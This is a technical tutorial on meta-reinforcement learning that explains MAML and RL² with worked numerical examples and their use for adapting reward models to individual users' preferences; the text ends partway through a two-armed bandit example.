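# Meta-reinforcement learning for few-shot adaptation, and its use in adapting agents to human feedback

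## What it means for a policy to adapt from a few examples

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, trains an agent on many related problems so that it can learn a new one from a handful of attempts. Most of the research dates from after 2016, and much of it uses simulated mazes and robots. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, where the new problem is often to learn a new person's preferences from a few choices or corrections.

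Meta-reinforcement learning is attractive because it lets agents adapt quickly to new problems. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning have mastered Go and steered balloons through the stratosphere, but they need a great deal of practice for each problem. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) illustrates the difference with a small navigation problem, in which an agent starts at the centre of a circle and must find an unmarked goal somewhere on the edge.

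### States, episodes, tasks and trials

The agent's *state* is its position. An *action* is a step in some direction. After each step the environment returns a number, the *reward*: say 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and in current work it is usually a neural network. One attempt, from the centre until time runs out after $T$ steps, is an *episode*. The *return* of an episode $\tau$ is its total reward,

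$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The states, the actions, the rewards, the starting position, the discount, the time limit and the rule for how actions change the state together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

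Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one MDP. If the goal lies due east throughout training, the resulting policy walks east, perhaps after hundreds of thousands of training steps. It will still walk east if the goal later moves north.

In meta-RL, each goal position is a separate *task*, an MDP of its own. Training and test tasks come from the *task distribution* $p(\mathcal{M})$. The tasks usually share their states and actions. They differ in the reward, as here, or in the dynamics, as they would if some circles were icy. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses the example of a racing game in which the car and the route stay the same but the track's slipperiness varies, so the driver has to find out how much grip there is.

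A *trial* is the $H$ episodes an agent gets on one task before a new task comes up. The goal stays fixed within a trial, so what the agent learns in one episode still holds in later ones. The *inner loop* adapts the policy within a trial, using a function $f_\theta$ that takes the data $\mathcal{D}$ collected so far and produces $\phi$, the task-specific part of the policy. The *outer loop* runs across many trials and adjusts $\theta$ so that the inner loop adapts better. People normally write the learning rule of a reinforcement learning algorithm by hand, but here the outer loop learns some or all of it, depending on the method. In MAML the inner loop is an ordinary gradient step from a learned starting point, and in RL² it is the changing memory of a recurrent network.

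### Which episodes count

Beck and colleagues write the objective of the outer loop as

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p(\mathcal{M})}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}_{K:H}}G(\tau)\,\Big|\,f_\theta,\mathcal{M}\Big]\Big].$$

The objective is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner loop runs on one task for a whole trial. The objective sums the returns from episode $K$ to the end of that trial, then averages the sum over the randomness within a trial and over tasks. Episodes are numbered from 0, so the first $K$ are practice and their returns don't count.

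The value of $K$ changes which policy is best. In a simplified version of the circle task, the goal is at one of eight equally likely points, and the agent has time to check one point per episode. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 per episode, while staying at the centre gives a certain 0.3. In a trial of two episodes with $K=0$, both episodes count, and staying at the centre twice gives 0.6. An agent that searches in the first episode has a one in eight chance of finding the goal and collecting 1 in both episodes. Otherwise it gets 0 in the first and stays at the centre for 0.3 in the second. Searching averages 0.51, so the best policy is to stay at the centre. With $K=1$, only the second episode counts. Searching in the first then sacrifices no reward and raises the expected score from 0.30 to 0.39, so the best policy is to search first.

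The length of the trial also matters, because more exploration is worthwhile when more episodes count. With $K=0$ and ten episodes, searching once and then taking the better of the two options earns about 3.6, against 3.0 for staying put. The two strategies break even at three episodes.

The right version depends on the application. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. If it gets free practice, it should search every drawer before it starts to cook; otherwise, it should look for the utensils while the water boils. Free practice also lets the agent take more risks, though these can still cause damage. An agent that serves a person is probably closer to $K=0$, with no free practice, because the person sits through every bad answer.

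The names for these settings are confusing. "Zero-shot" often means $K=0$, even though the agent still adapts during the trial. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, call the same setting cumulative-reward meta-RL, and they found that training can fail even when the trial is long enough for searching to raise total return. Early in training, an agent that finds the goal by chance does not reliably go back to it. Searching therefore lowers its total return, so the outer loop trains the agent not to search, and without searching it never gets the chance to learn to go back.

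Norman and Clune's simplest test used bandits, which are slot machines with several arms of unknown payout. The first arm always paid better than average but was not the best. RL² earned a mean total of 56. Their own method, which trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, earned 128, and two textbook bandit rules without meta-learning earned 117 and 123. Norman and Clune were evaluating their own method, but they also ran versions of two of their three test domains in which exploring required no early sacrifice. The standard methods improved substantially there, which suggests that the sacrifice caused their poor results.

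### Why the best policy needs a history

Nobody tells the agent which task it is in. At the start of the fourth episode, the agent is back at the centre, in the same state as at the start of the first, but the right action is different because it has since found the goal in the north-east. A policy that depends only on the current state must behave the same way in both cases, so no such policy can be best over the whole trial.

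Formally, this makes meta-RL a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. The full state is the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s)$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the task, which is hidden and stays fixed for the trial, and $s$ is the agent's position. At each step the agent observes its position, its previous action and the reward that followed. POMDPs outside meta-RL often leave the reward out of the observation, but the agent needs it here because on the circle it is the only evidence of where the goal is. A whole trial of $H$ episodes is one episode of the POMDP.

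In a POMDP, an optimal policy depends either on the entire history or on a summary that keeps everything relevant in it. One such summary is the posterior, or belief, which is the probability of each possible task given the evidence so far. With eight candidate points, the belief starts at 1/8 for each. After the agent finds three points empty, the belief is 1/5 for each of the other five, and once it finds the reward, the belief is 1 for that point. Some methods estimate the belief explicitly. Others train a network to extract the relevant information from the raw history. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026), for example, uses a value function that takes the history as input and never computes the posterior. A policy that makes the best possible use of the exact belief is Bayes-optimal, but computing one is intractable for all but the simplest problems.

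Beck and colleagues point out that the agent only has to identify the differences between tasks that change the optimal policy, so its belief need not cover everything about a task. A robot chef, for example, can ignore the decorations on the kitchen wall. Likewise, an agent answering a user should only need to ask about the few preferences that affect the current answer.

### What sets it apart from multi-task training and fine-tuning

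Multi-task reinforcement learning also trains one policy on many tasks, but unlike in meta-RL, the agent receives a description of each task. On the circle, the description could be the goal's coordinates. The agent then walks straight to the goal and never learns to search, because it never has to. This makes the problem easier but leaves the agent dependent on the description. If the designer merely numbers the tasks, a new number carries no information about where the goal is, whereas a meta-RL agent can still search for it.

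Pretraining followed by fine-tuning is the closer alternative to meta-reinforcement learning. The agent trains on one or more tasks, then continues training on the new one. The pretraining does not take the later fine-tuning into account, so a robot chef that cooks well in its training kitchen may have no good way of finding the pots in a new one.

In experiments, that extra preparation has not always been worthwhile. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) compared three meta-RL methods with multi-task pretraining followed by fine-tuning. It tested them on unseen levels of a video game, unseen robot-arm tasks and unseen Atari games, and fine-tuning did as well or better on all three benchmarks. RL², one of the meta-RL methods, did not improve at all on the video game's 20 test levels.

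Two features of that study limit what it implies for learning from a few examples. Fine-tuning used 2 million environment steps on each new level, far too many to count as few-shot. The design also assumed that a single observation reveals the task, as one frame is enough to tell Pong from Breakout. The agent therefore didn't have to work out which task it faced, which is most of what meta-RL is for. Mandi and colleagues suspect that PEARL, which infers the task from recent experience, did badly on the robot arm because it never needed to infer anything in training. Their criticism of the field's usual tests still seems right. Running forwards and running backwards are variations of one task, so adapting between them is little evidence that an agent can adapt to a different one.

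*Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) reached a compatible result for agents that learn by imitation. With more examples per new task, fine-tuning became more practical because it doesn't require meta-training. The case for meta-RL is therefore strongest when there are very few examples and the task is not immediately obvious.

### The bargain

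Meta-training needs far more data than ordinary training because it fits a whole learning procedure, often across many tasks. A procedure that fits one family of tasks may also do badly outside it. In return, the agent learns quickly when data are scarce. This tradeoff makes sense when agents must adapt often. For example, a company that sells cooking robots can do the meta-training once, and each robot can then adapt quickly to its own kitchen.

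Standard meta-RL can still fail on tasks unlike those in training. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained agents to walk from the origin to a hidden goal while wind pushed them in an unknown direction. Training covered every wind direction but no goals in the upper-left quadrant. Standard meta-RL did slightly better than their hybrid method on new goals in the three familiar quadrants, but the hybrid did much better in the missing one. They also trained a simulated walker in 10,000 variations of body and floor, rewarding it only for walking. At test time, the standard agent could not adapt to rewards for walking backwards or crouching.

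The hybrid adds practice without rewards, in which the agent learns to pursue many possible objectives. It adapted in both experiments, but slowly, and was still improving after 20 episodes in the wind problem. It failed on the five unseen tasks of Meta-World, a robot-arm benchmark. This is some progress in the range of tasks an agent can adapt to, but tasks that require a new skill remain hard.

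### When the signal comes from a person

So far the environment has supplied a reward at the goal, but much of what people want from an agent has no built-in reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, a task whose reward function is hard to write down. The paper instead uses *preference queries*, in which a person watches two clips of behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a *reward model* learns to score behaviour so that the scores fit the person's answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the policy on those scores.

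The link between answers and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each option $i$ a strength $p_i>0$, and let the chance that a person prefers $i$ to $j$ be $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. The usual next step, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to write each strength as $p_i=e^{r_i}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ leaves

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} .$$

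A score gap of 1 gives $1/(1+0.368)$, or a 73% chance that the higher-scoring option is preferred. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A raw score means nothing on its own, because adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions the same. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. For clips, Christiano and colleagues use the total predicted reward over the clip as $r$.

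Fitting the model means lowering the sum of $-\log P$ over the choices people made. If the model scores the first clip 1 higher than the second, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks the first clip and 1.31 when they pick the second. In the second case, the update narrows the gap between the scores.

The formula is convenient but has known faults. It gives almost no chance of a wrong answer when the gap is large, yet people misread and misclick at any gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the 73% prediction to 71% and caps predictions at 95%, however large the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the formula makes comparisons mathematically tractable without implying that human values are literally a single number. Researchers should therefore judge a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons it has not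 seen and by the behaviour it leads to.

The number of answers an agent needs depends on how reliable they are. Suppose a person knows which of eight points is the goal, and the agent can ask which of two walks ended nearer to it. If the answers are always right, each well-chosen question halves the candidates, so three questions are enough to find the goal. If each answer is only 73% reliable, it carries about 0.16 bits of information instead of 1, and the agent needs about nineteen questions at best. Real tasks have required many more. In the 2017 study, every task started from scratch, and contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task, which took between 30 minutes and five hours. Few people would give that much feedback to teach a chatbot that they like short answers.

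One solution is to treat each user as a task. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for language models in *One Adapts to Any*. They split each person's comparisons into a support set, from which the inner loop learns, and a held-out set for scoring the result. The outer loop uses those scores to improve the starting point for everyone. They argue that a separate model for each person overfits a few comparisons, and that a single model for everybody cannot capture individual tastes.

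*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a simple example of the second failure. One user prefers a formal reply and another a casual one, so the shared model scores the two replies about equally and satisfies neither user. An uneven split is arguably worse. If seven users in ten prefer the formal reply, the best single gap between the two scores is $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85, and a policy that maximizes those scores will write formally to all ten users.

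The analogy between users and tasks is imperfect. The POMDP above assumes that the goal on the circle stays fixed for the whole trial, but a user may change their mind partway through.

### The decisions a builder makes

Anyone who builds such an agent has to settle five things, roughly in this order.

1. Choose the training tasks. This comes first because later choices may not repair a gap here, as the missing quadrant showed. With people, the question is whose preferences go into training, and whether future users will resemble them.

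2. Decide what adapts. It can be all of the policy's weights, a few of them, a memory, or a short vector that stands for the task. Beck and colleagues describe a trade-off: an inner loop with a built-in gradient step copes better with unfamiliar tasks, while one that the outer loop learns entirely from data can adapt faster on familiar ones. Cai and colleagues adapt very little per user, only the weights that mix a set of shared reward functions.

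3. Pick the signal. Rewards, comparisons, demonstrations and written corrections are all candidates. The signal in use can differ from the one in training, for instance when a simulator supplies rewards first and a person answers questions later.

4. Set the budget. This covers $K$ and $H$, and also the unit, since "five shots" could mean five episodes or five comparisons. Hoppmann and Scholz separate adaptation speed, which is improvement per training step, from sample efficiency, which is improvement per example. A medical system with few records per patient needs the second. A self-driving car has to do well on its first attempt.

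5. Plan the test. The test tasks must be ones that the agent never trained on, because new episodes of old tasks only measure memory. For personalization that means new people. It is worth adding some tasks from outside the training distribution, along with a fine-tuned baseline on the same budget of examples.

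## Adapting by a few gradient steps

The obvious way to adapt a policy is to change its weights, as ordinary training does. Training computes the gradient of a loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the other way, usually thousands of times. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML also adapts by gradient steps, but it first trains the initial weights so that one or a few steps on a little data from a new task produce a good model. "Model-agnostic" means that the method works with any model that gradient descent can train, from image classifiers to policies.

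### One round of meta-training

The procedure is easier to follow with labelled examples than with episodes. Let $\theta$ be the initial weights and $L_i$ the loss on task $i$.

1. Draw a batch of tasks. For each one, measure the loss on the support set and take a step of size $\alpha$, which gives the adapted weights $\phi_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{sup}}(\theta)$.
2. Score $\phi_i$ on the held-out set from the same task.
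3. Work out how that held-out loss would change if the initial weights changed:

$$\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{held}}(\phi_i)=\big(I-\alpha\nabla^2L_i^{\text{sup}}(\theta)\big)\,\nabla L_i^{\text{held}}(\phi_i).$$

4. Add these gradients up over the batch, move $\theta$ a small step downhill, and discard the adapted copies.

On a new task, only the first step remains.

The third step separates MAML from ordinary training. The initial weights affect the held-out score only through the update, so the derivative has to pass through the update, which produces the bracket. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\nabla^2L$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. If a task's loss curves sharply, a single step already removes most of the error, and the bracket reduces that task's influence on the initial weights, while tasks whose losses curve gently keep nearly all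 of their influence.

### A starting point that looks worse

Suppose the model has a single weight $\theta$ and there are two tasks. Task A has loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0. Task B has loss $\tfrac12\cdot4\cdot(\theta-10)^2$, which is lowest at 10 and has four times the curvature. The inner step size is 0.2, and each task uses the same loss for adapting and for scoring.

Joint training minimizes the sum of the two losses before adaptation, which gives $\theta=8$. This is closer to B's optimum because the same error adds more loss on B. But one gradient step multiplies the distance to A's optimum by 0.8 and the distance to B's by only 0.2, so the starting point matters less for B. MAML minimizes the total loss after that step, $0.32\,\theta^2+0.08\,(\theta-10)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=2$.

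| Method | Start | Total loss before adapting | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 8 | 40 | 20.8 | 13.1 |
| First-order MAML | 5 | 62.5 | 10 | 5.2 |
| MAML | 2 | 130 | 6.4 | 1.0 |

Comparing the starting points before adaptation would favor the wrong one. The advantage also depends on the number of gradient steps. After ten steps, both totals are close to zero, at 0.37 from the joint start and 0.02 from MAML's.

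First-order MAML (middle row) is a common shortcut that leaves out the bracketed term. It still computes the gradient at the adapted weights, so it does better than joint training, but it ignores the difference in curvature and stops halfway between the tasks.

If both losses were equally curved, joint training and MAML would both start at 5. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, proved a general version of this result for linear regression with a mixture of easy and hard tasks. A hard task is one on which gradient descent converges slowly, like A in this example. MAML gains substantially only if the tasks differ in hardness and the hard tasks' solutions lie close together, far from the centre of the easy ones.

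### The same loop with rollouts

For a policy, the loss is the negative of the expected return. The agent can't differentiate it directly, because it doesn't know how the environment turns actions into states and rewards. It estimates the gradient from rollouts, which are episodes that it runs to collect data:

$$\nabla J(\theta)\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(G(\tau_n)-b\big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t).$$

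Here $b$ is a baseline, roughly the return that the policy usually gets. The update makes an action more likely if its episode's return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. This estimator is called REINFORCE, and methods of this kind are called policy-gradient methods.

MAML needs such estimates in both loops. The initial policy runs a batch of episodes on a task, and one gradient step on that batch gives the adapted policy. The adapted policy then runs a fresh batch on the same task. This batch serves as the held-out set, and the outer loop uses its returns to improve the initial weights. Every further inner step needs another new batch, because the old one contains only the old policy's behavior. Hoppmann and Scholz note that this makes MAML on-policy, meaning it learns only from data its current policies have just produced.

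Usually only the final batch counts towards the objective, so MAML belongs to the setting with free practice, where $K$ is at least 1. The adapted policy can still be a function of the current state alone, because its weights reflect the history. However, the weights stay fixed during a batch, so an agent that finds the goal in the first episode of a twenty-episode batch can't use that discovery in the second.

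### The original control experiments

Finn and colleagues tested the method on simulated movement. In the simplest task, a point moved through a unit square towards a goal whose position it was not given, and the reward was the negative squared distance to the goal. Meta-training used 20 episodes per update, and testing used 40. In the harder tasks, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" had to run forwards or backwards, or at a target speed. Each update in these tasks used 20 episodes of up to 200 steps, except in the ant's direction task, which used 40 episodes.

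A second version adapted only a short vector fed into the network (a context vector) and kept the weights fixed. The table gives average returns for both versions.

| Task and what adapts | No update | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, all weights | −40.4 | −11.7 | −3.3 | −3.2 |
| Point, context vector | −42.4 | −13.9 | −5.2 | −3.2 |
| Cheetah direction, all weights | −50.7 | 293.2 | 313.5 | 315.7 |
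| Cheetah direction, context vector | −40.5 | −44.1 | −38.3 | −42.5 |

After one gradient update with MAML, a simulated cheetah that had been making no useful progress ran in the right direction. Adapting only a context vector worked on the point-mass task but failed on the cheetah, which Finn and colleagues attributed to a less flexible meta-optimization. Later methods have made small adaptive vectors work better, so this result doesn't rule out the approach.

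Pretraining on all the tasks and then fine-tuning adapted much more slowly than MAML, and was sometimes worse than starting from random weights, probably because the tasks contradict one another. The forwards and backwards tasks look the same from the starting position, so a single policy for both learns something like their average. The pretrained network also adapted more slowly when fitting a new sine wave from five points. After ten gradient steps, its squared error was 2.19, compared with 0.35 for MAML.

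These results established the method, but the tests were easy. The direction problem has only two possible tasks, so the agent was tested on a task it had already seen in training. Adaptation also took more data than "few-shot" suggests, since one update for the cheetah used 20 episodes, or up to 4,000 time steps. Meta-training ran for up to 500 rounds of 40 tasks each, or up to about 160 million steps if the batch collected after each update was as large as the one before it.

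### Noisy gradients and credit for exploring

A gradient estimate from a few episodes is mostly noise, because the return depends on many random actions and the formula does not separate their effects. Beck and colleagues point out that a REINFORCE step can even make the policy worse. In their example, a robot chef might touch a hot stove several times before its gradient estimate was good enough to stop it. Collecting more episodes reduces the noise, but meta-learning was meant to reduce the number of episodes needed.

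Sparse rewards make this worse. Suppose that, on the circle with the hidden goal, none of the first batch of walks reaches the goal. Every return is then 0, the estimated gradient is 0, and the agent doesn't adapt at all. The initial policy therefore has to search well, and the outer loop has to train it to search. With one episode $\tau_0$ before the update and one episode $\tau_1$ after it, the exact gradient of the objective is

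$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[G(\tau_1)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[G(\tau_1)\big(\nabla_\theta\log p(\tau_1;\phi_1)+\nabla_\theta\log p(\tau_0;\theta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term adjusts the initial weights so that the same practice data would lead to a better update. The second changes which practice data the agent collects. If the agent found the goal by wandering on its first walk and scored well on its second as a result, this term makes such wandering more likely.

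Many implementations drop the second term, which Beck and colleagues call a sampling correction. This biases the gradient, because exploration gets no credit for the return it made possible. But keeping the term often does more harm than good, because it multiplies a noisy return by another random quantity. Several later estimators accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Omitting the term seems reasonable when the reward is dense, as in the 2017 experiments, where almost any movement gives information about the goal. It is much harder to justify when the agent is rewarded only at the goal.

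### The price of second derivatives

The bracket in the meta-gradient contains second derivatives, which require an extra backward pass through the network and more memory. On a standard image-classification test, Finn and colleagues found that leaving them out sped up the network computation by about a third and barely changed accuracy. With one example per class, accuracy was 48.1% without second derivatives and 48.7% with them; with five examples, it was 63.2% without and 63.1% with. They suggest that networks of the type they used are close to linear locally, so the second derivatives are often near zero. Omitting them can do more harm on other problems, as in the two-task example, where it raised the final loss from 6.4 to 10.

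Zhang, Yan and Liu (2025), in *Directed-MAML*, try to reduce the number of rounds instead. Their tasks differ in a physical quantity, such as gravity between 5 and 15 m/s². Before each ordinary MAML round, the algorithm takes one gradient step on the task with the average value, which takes little computation. It converged faster than standard MAML on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and crossing a road junction. Zhang and colleagues advise making this extra step smaller than the outer loop's to avoid overfitting to the average task, but the settings they list make it five times larger. The method also needs tasks with a meaningful average, so it would not suit a choice between running forwards and running backwards, where the average is standing still.

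### Sensitivity to the mix of tasks

MAML takes the task distribution as given, but in reinforcement learning somebody has to choose it. Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the point-navigation experiment and changed only the square from which they drew the training goals. With each coordinate between −0.5 and 0.5, the usual setting, training converged for all five random seeds. It converged for three seeds with ±0.3, two with ±1.0, and one with ±2.0, the full range of test goals.

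The results for a simulated humanoid were odder. An agent trained on headings from 0 to 180 degrees earned an average return of 221 at 30 degrees. An agent trained on the mirrored range, 180 to 360 degrees, earned 81 at 330 degrees, though by symmetry the two should score about the same. Some of that gap is surely due to chance, since there were five seeds and the spreads were large, but anyone who trains a single agent faces the same randomness.

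Their remedy is a curriculum, which selects training tasks as learning proceeds instead of drawing them uniformly. A classifier tries to distinguish the agent's behaviour before adaptation from its behaviour afterwards, and a second learner proposes tasks and earns more reward when the classifier succeeds. This needs no extra rollouts, because MAML already collects them before and after adaptation. The aim is to find tasks that are still hard after adaptation, but the classifier measures this only indirectly, because the change it detects could equally be an improvement.

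The curriculum clearly helped on point navigation, both inside and outside the training range. It made little difference on the ant tasks. On the humanoid it generally made training steadier, but it did not eliminate *negative adaptation*, where the policy does worse after the gradient step than before. On tasks where the humanoid already did badly, its performance tended to stagnate or get worse. A curriculum is therefore worth trying when training is unstable, but it can't replace a sensible choice of tasks.

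### The challenge from fine-tuning

In a 2022 comparison, Mandi and colleagues found that multi-task pretraining followed by fine-tuning did as well as or better than meta-RL. This result is directly relevant to MAML, which also adapts by gradient steps and differs only in how it chooses the starting weights.

| Benchmark | Training tasks | New tasks | Adaptation budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
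| Procgen (the video game Coinrun) | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 20 levels | 2 million steps per level | Fine-tuning best at every training size |
| RLBench (robot arm) | 10 tasks with 5 demonstrations each | 1 task, over five splits | Practice plus 0, 1 or 2 demonstrations | Fine-tuning level with the gradient-based method or better |
| Atari | Up to 10 games | 5 games | 100,000 steps per game | Training from scratch competitive with everything |

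The gradient-based method in the comparison was Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML. Reptile takes several gradient steps on one task and then moves the initial weights part of the way towards the resulting weights, without computing second derivatives. Mandi and colleagues chose it because it is easy to implement and had matched MAML in earlier work outside reinforcement learning. They also cite a study in which fine-tuning beat MAML itself on robot-arm tasks.

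Part of Reptile's deficit on Coinrun arose before any adaptation. After training on 10,000 levels, it averaged a reward of 5.3 on those same levels, compared with 7.5 for multi-task training. With 100 levels, the two were almost equal, at 9.5 and 9.7. So Reptile performed worse when trained on a large and varied set of levels, which is a different fault from adapting badly. The Atari result is less informative because, if an agent with no pretraining does about as well as pretrained ones, little carried over between games and the test can't show which pretraining method is better.

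The finding carries over poorly to small budgets and to tasks that look alike. Two million steps is 500 times what the 2017 cheetah used for one update, and the two-task example shows that a long budget removes the advantage of a good starting point. When the agent can tell tasks apart by sight, one network can also learn them all without averaging contradictory behaviours. When Mandi and colleagues tried the easier problem of pushing buttons of unseen colours, every method could do it without adapting.

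An older comparison is harder to dismiss because it used small budgets and the field's own benchmarks. In *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning*, Gao and Sener (2020) gave MAML and joint training the same number of simulated steps, then allowed each up to five updates with a few episodes per update. Joint training was as good or better in five of the eight environments. MAML did better in two, once it had enough training data and at least one update, and the ranking kept changing in the remaining one.

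Gao and Sener explain this as a trade-off between two errors. MAML has the better objective, so it scored 6.4 against 20.8 in the two-task example. But that example used exact gradients. With noisy gradients, MAML's objective is harder to optimize, and MAML spends half its data on the inner step. In the theoretical bounds they use, the data needed to bring the gradient down to a size $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ for joint training and $1/\epsilon^6$ for MAML, so halving $\epsilon$ takes 16 times as much data for joint training and 64 times as much for MAML. MAML is worth using only if its objective is much better suited to the tasks and there is enough training data to exploit that. The eight environments did not include running forwards or backwards, where a joint policy has to average two opposite behaviours, so these results are compatible with the 2017 results.

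### An instruction in place of the first rollouts

Much of the trouble comes from the first batch of episodes, and sometimes a sentence can replace it. Singla, Natarajan and Diddigi (2026), in *From Trajectories to Instructions*, introduce LA-MAML, or Language Adapted MAML, in which the inner loop is

$$\phi=\theta+\delta\,g(\text{instruction}).$$

A pretrained language model, whose weights stay fixed, turns the instruction into a list of numbers. A small trainable network then turns those numbers into an offset for the policy's weights, and $\delta$ sets the offset's size. The outer loop runs the adapted policy and trains $\theta$ and the small network together. On a new task the agent needs one instruction and no practice episodes.

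Singla and colleagues tested LA-MAML in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as opening a particular door and gets a reward only if it succeeds. LA-MAML took fewer steps on average than MAML in all seven environments, with failed episodes counted at the step limit. The gap was smallest for going to a nearby object (43.6 steps against 44.2) and largest for opening a door (204 against 561). A training round on the door task took 10 seconds with LA-MAML and 25 with MAML.

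MAML has to work from sparse rewards, so LA-MAML is better compared with a policy that takes the instruction as an extra input. That policy needed 463 steps on the door task and did worse than LA-MAML in every environment. Using language to change the weights therefore seems to help beyond the information in the words. In a separate run, removing the offset at test time increased the steps needed on the door task from 194 to 451, so the agent depends on the offset.

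This method keeps little of MAML, since it takes no gradient step and the agent learns nothing from experience on the new task. If the instruction is wrong or incomplete, the inner loop cannot correct it. BabyAI's instructions follow fixed templates that reliably name the object or goal, but people's requests are often vague, and Singla and colleagues leave vaguer or mistaken language to future work. Still, when someone can state what they want, one sentence is far easier to collect than twenty episodes.

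### When to choose it, and how failure shows

Gradient-based adaptation suits problems where a new task allows dozens of easy-to-run episodes with informative rewards, and where future tasks may differ from the training ones. The inner loop is still an ordinary learning algorithm, so with enough data it can keep improving on a task unlike any in training. Beck and colleagues expect that a robot chef adapted this way could eventually learn to use a stove it had never seen. The method works poorly when the agent must adapt within an episode, or when a person has to sit through every attempt. The noise is less of a problem when the inner step fits labelled comparisons instead of rollouts, as when Cai and colleagues adapt a reward model to one user.

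Joint training followed by fine-tuning, on the same budget of episodes, is worth trying before meta-training. It takes less compute, and the evidence suggests it has a good chance of doing as well.

A low return before adaptation doesn't mean the method has failed, as the start at $\theta=2$ shows. The return after each update, measured separately for every task, is more informative. If it hardly changes, the agent is relying on what it learned in pretraining. If it falls, the step is too large or the gradient too noisy. In the two-task example, a step size of 0.6 would overshoot B's optimum and leave the weight 40% further from it than at the start. Later updates can also undo the gains from the first. On the robot-arm benchmark Meta-World, Atamuradov (2025), in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, found that on two unseen tasks the first update helped,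 but the next ones brought smaller gains or losses. Success on unseen tasks also levelled off and then slipped while success on the training tasks kept rising, so the last checkpoint may not be the best.

Averages can hide this. When Mehta and colleagues plotted the ant's performance separately for each target speed, it improved steadily over training only at speeds near zero, which require little more than standing still.

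## Adapting through memory

An agent with a memory can use what it has just observed at the next step, while an agent that adapts by gradient steps must first finish a batch of episodes. The memory-based agent's weights stay fixed after meta-training, and everything it learns about a new task is held in its stored record of what has happened so far. This is called in-context adaptation, and it is also how a chatbot adapts to a few examples pasted into its prompt.

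### RL²

*RL$^2$* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) builds the policy from a recurrent neural network, which passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step the network receives the current state, the previous action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It returns a new hidden state and a probability for each possible action. The agent keeps the hidden state between episodes of the same task and clears it when a new task begins. In principle, a person's answer to a preference query could replace the reward.

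The outer loop is an ordinary RL algorithm that treats the whole trial as one long episode and maximizes the total reward, so $K=0$. Suppose the agent finds the hidden goal by chance during its first walk on the circle. If the weights happen to preserve some information about the goal's location, later walks earn more reward, and the algorithm reinforces those weights. It also reinforces searching in the first episode, because that leads to more reward later. The agent can therefore learn to explore and update its beliefs without hand-written rules for either. Beck and colleagues call such methods "black box" because the learning algorithm is hidden inside the network.

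### A two-armed bandit, pull by pull

A slot machine has two arms, A and B. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and either is equally likely to be the good one. Let the memory be a single number $m$ that starts at 0, and let the network update it after each pull by

$$m \leftarrow m + 1.39\,x\,y,$$

where $x$ is $+1$ for arm A and $-1$ for arm B, and $y$ is $+1$ for a payout and $-1$ for none. The agent pulls A if $m$ is positive, B if it is negative, and either if it is zero. Since 1.39 is the logarithm of 80/20, $m$ is the log odds that A is the good arm, so it holds the agent's whole belief about the task.

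| Pull | $m$ before | Chance that A is the good arm | Arm pulled | Payout | $m$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | A | No | −1.39 |
| 2 | −1.39 | 20% | B | Yes | −2.77 |
| 3 | −2.77 | 6% | B | No | −1.39 |
| 4 | −1.39 | 20% | B | Yes | −2.77 |

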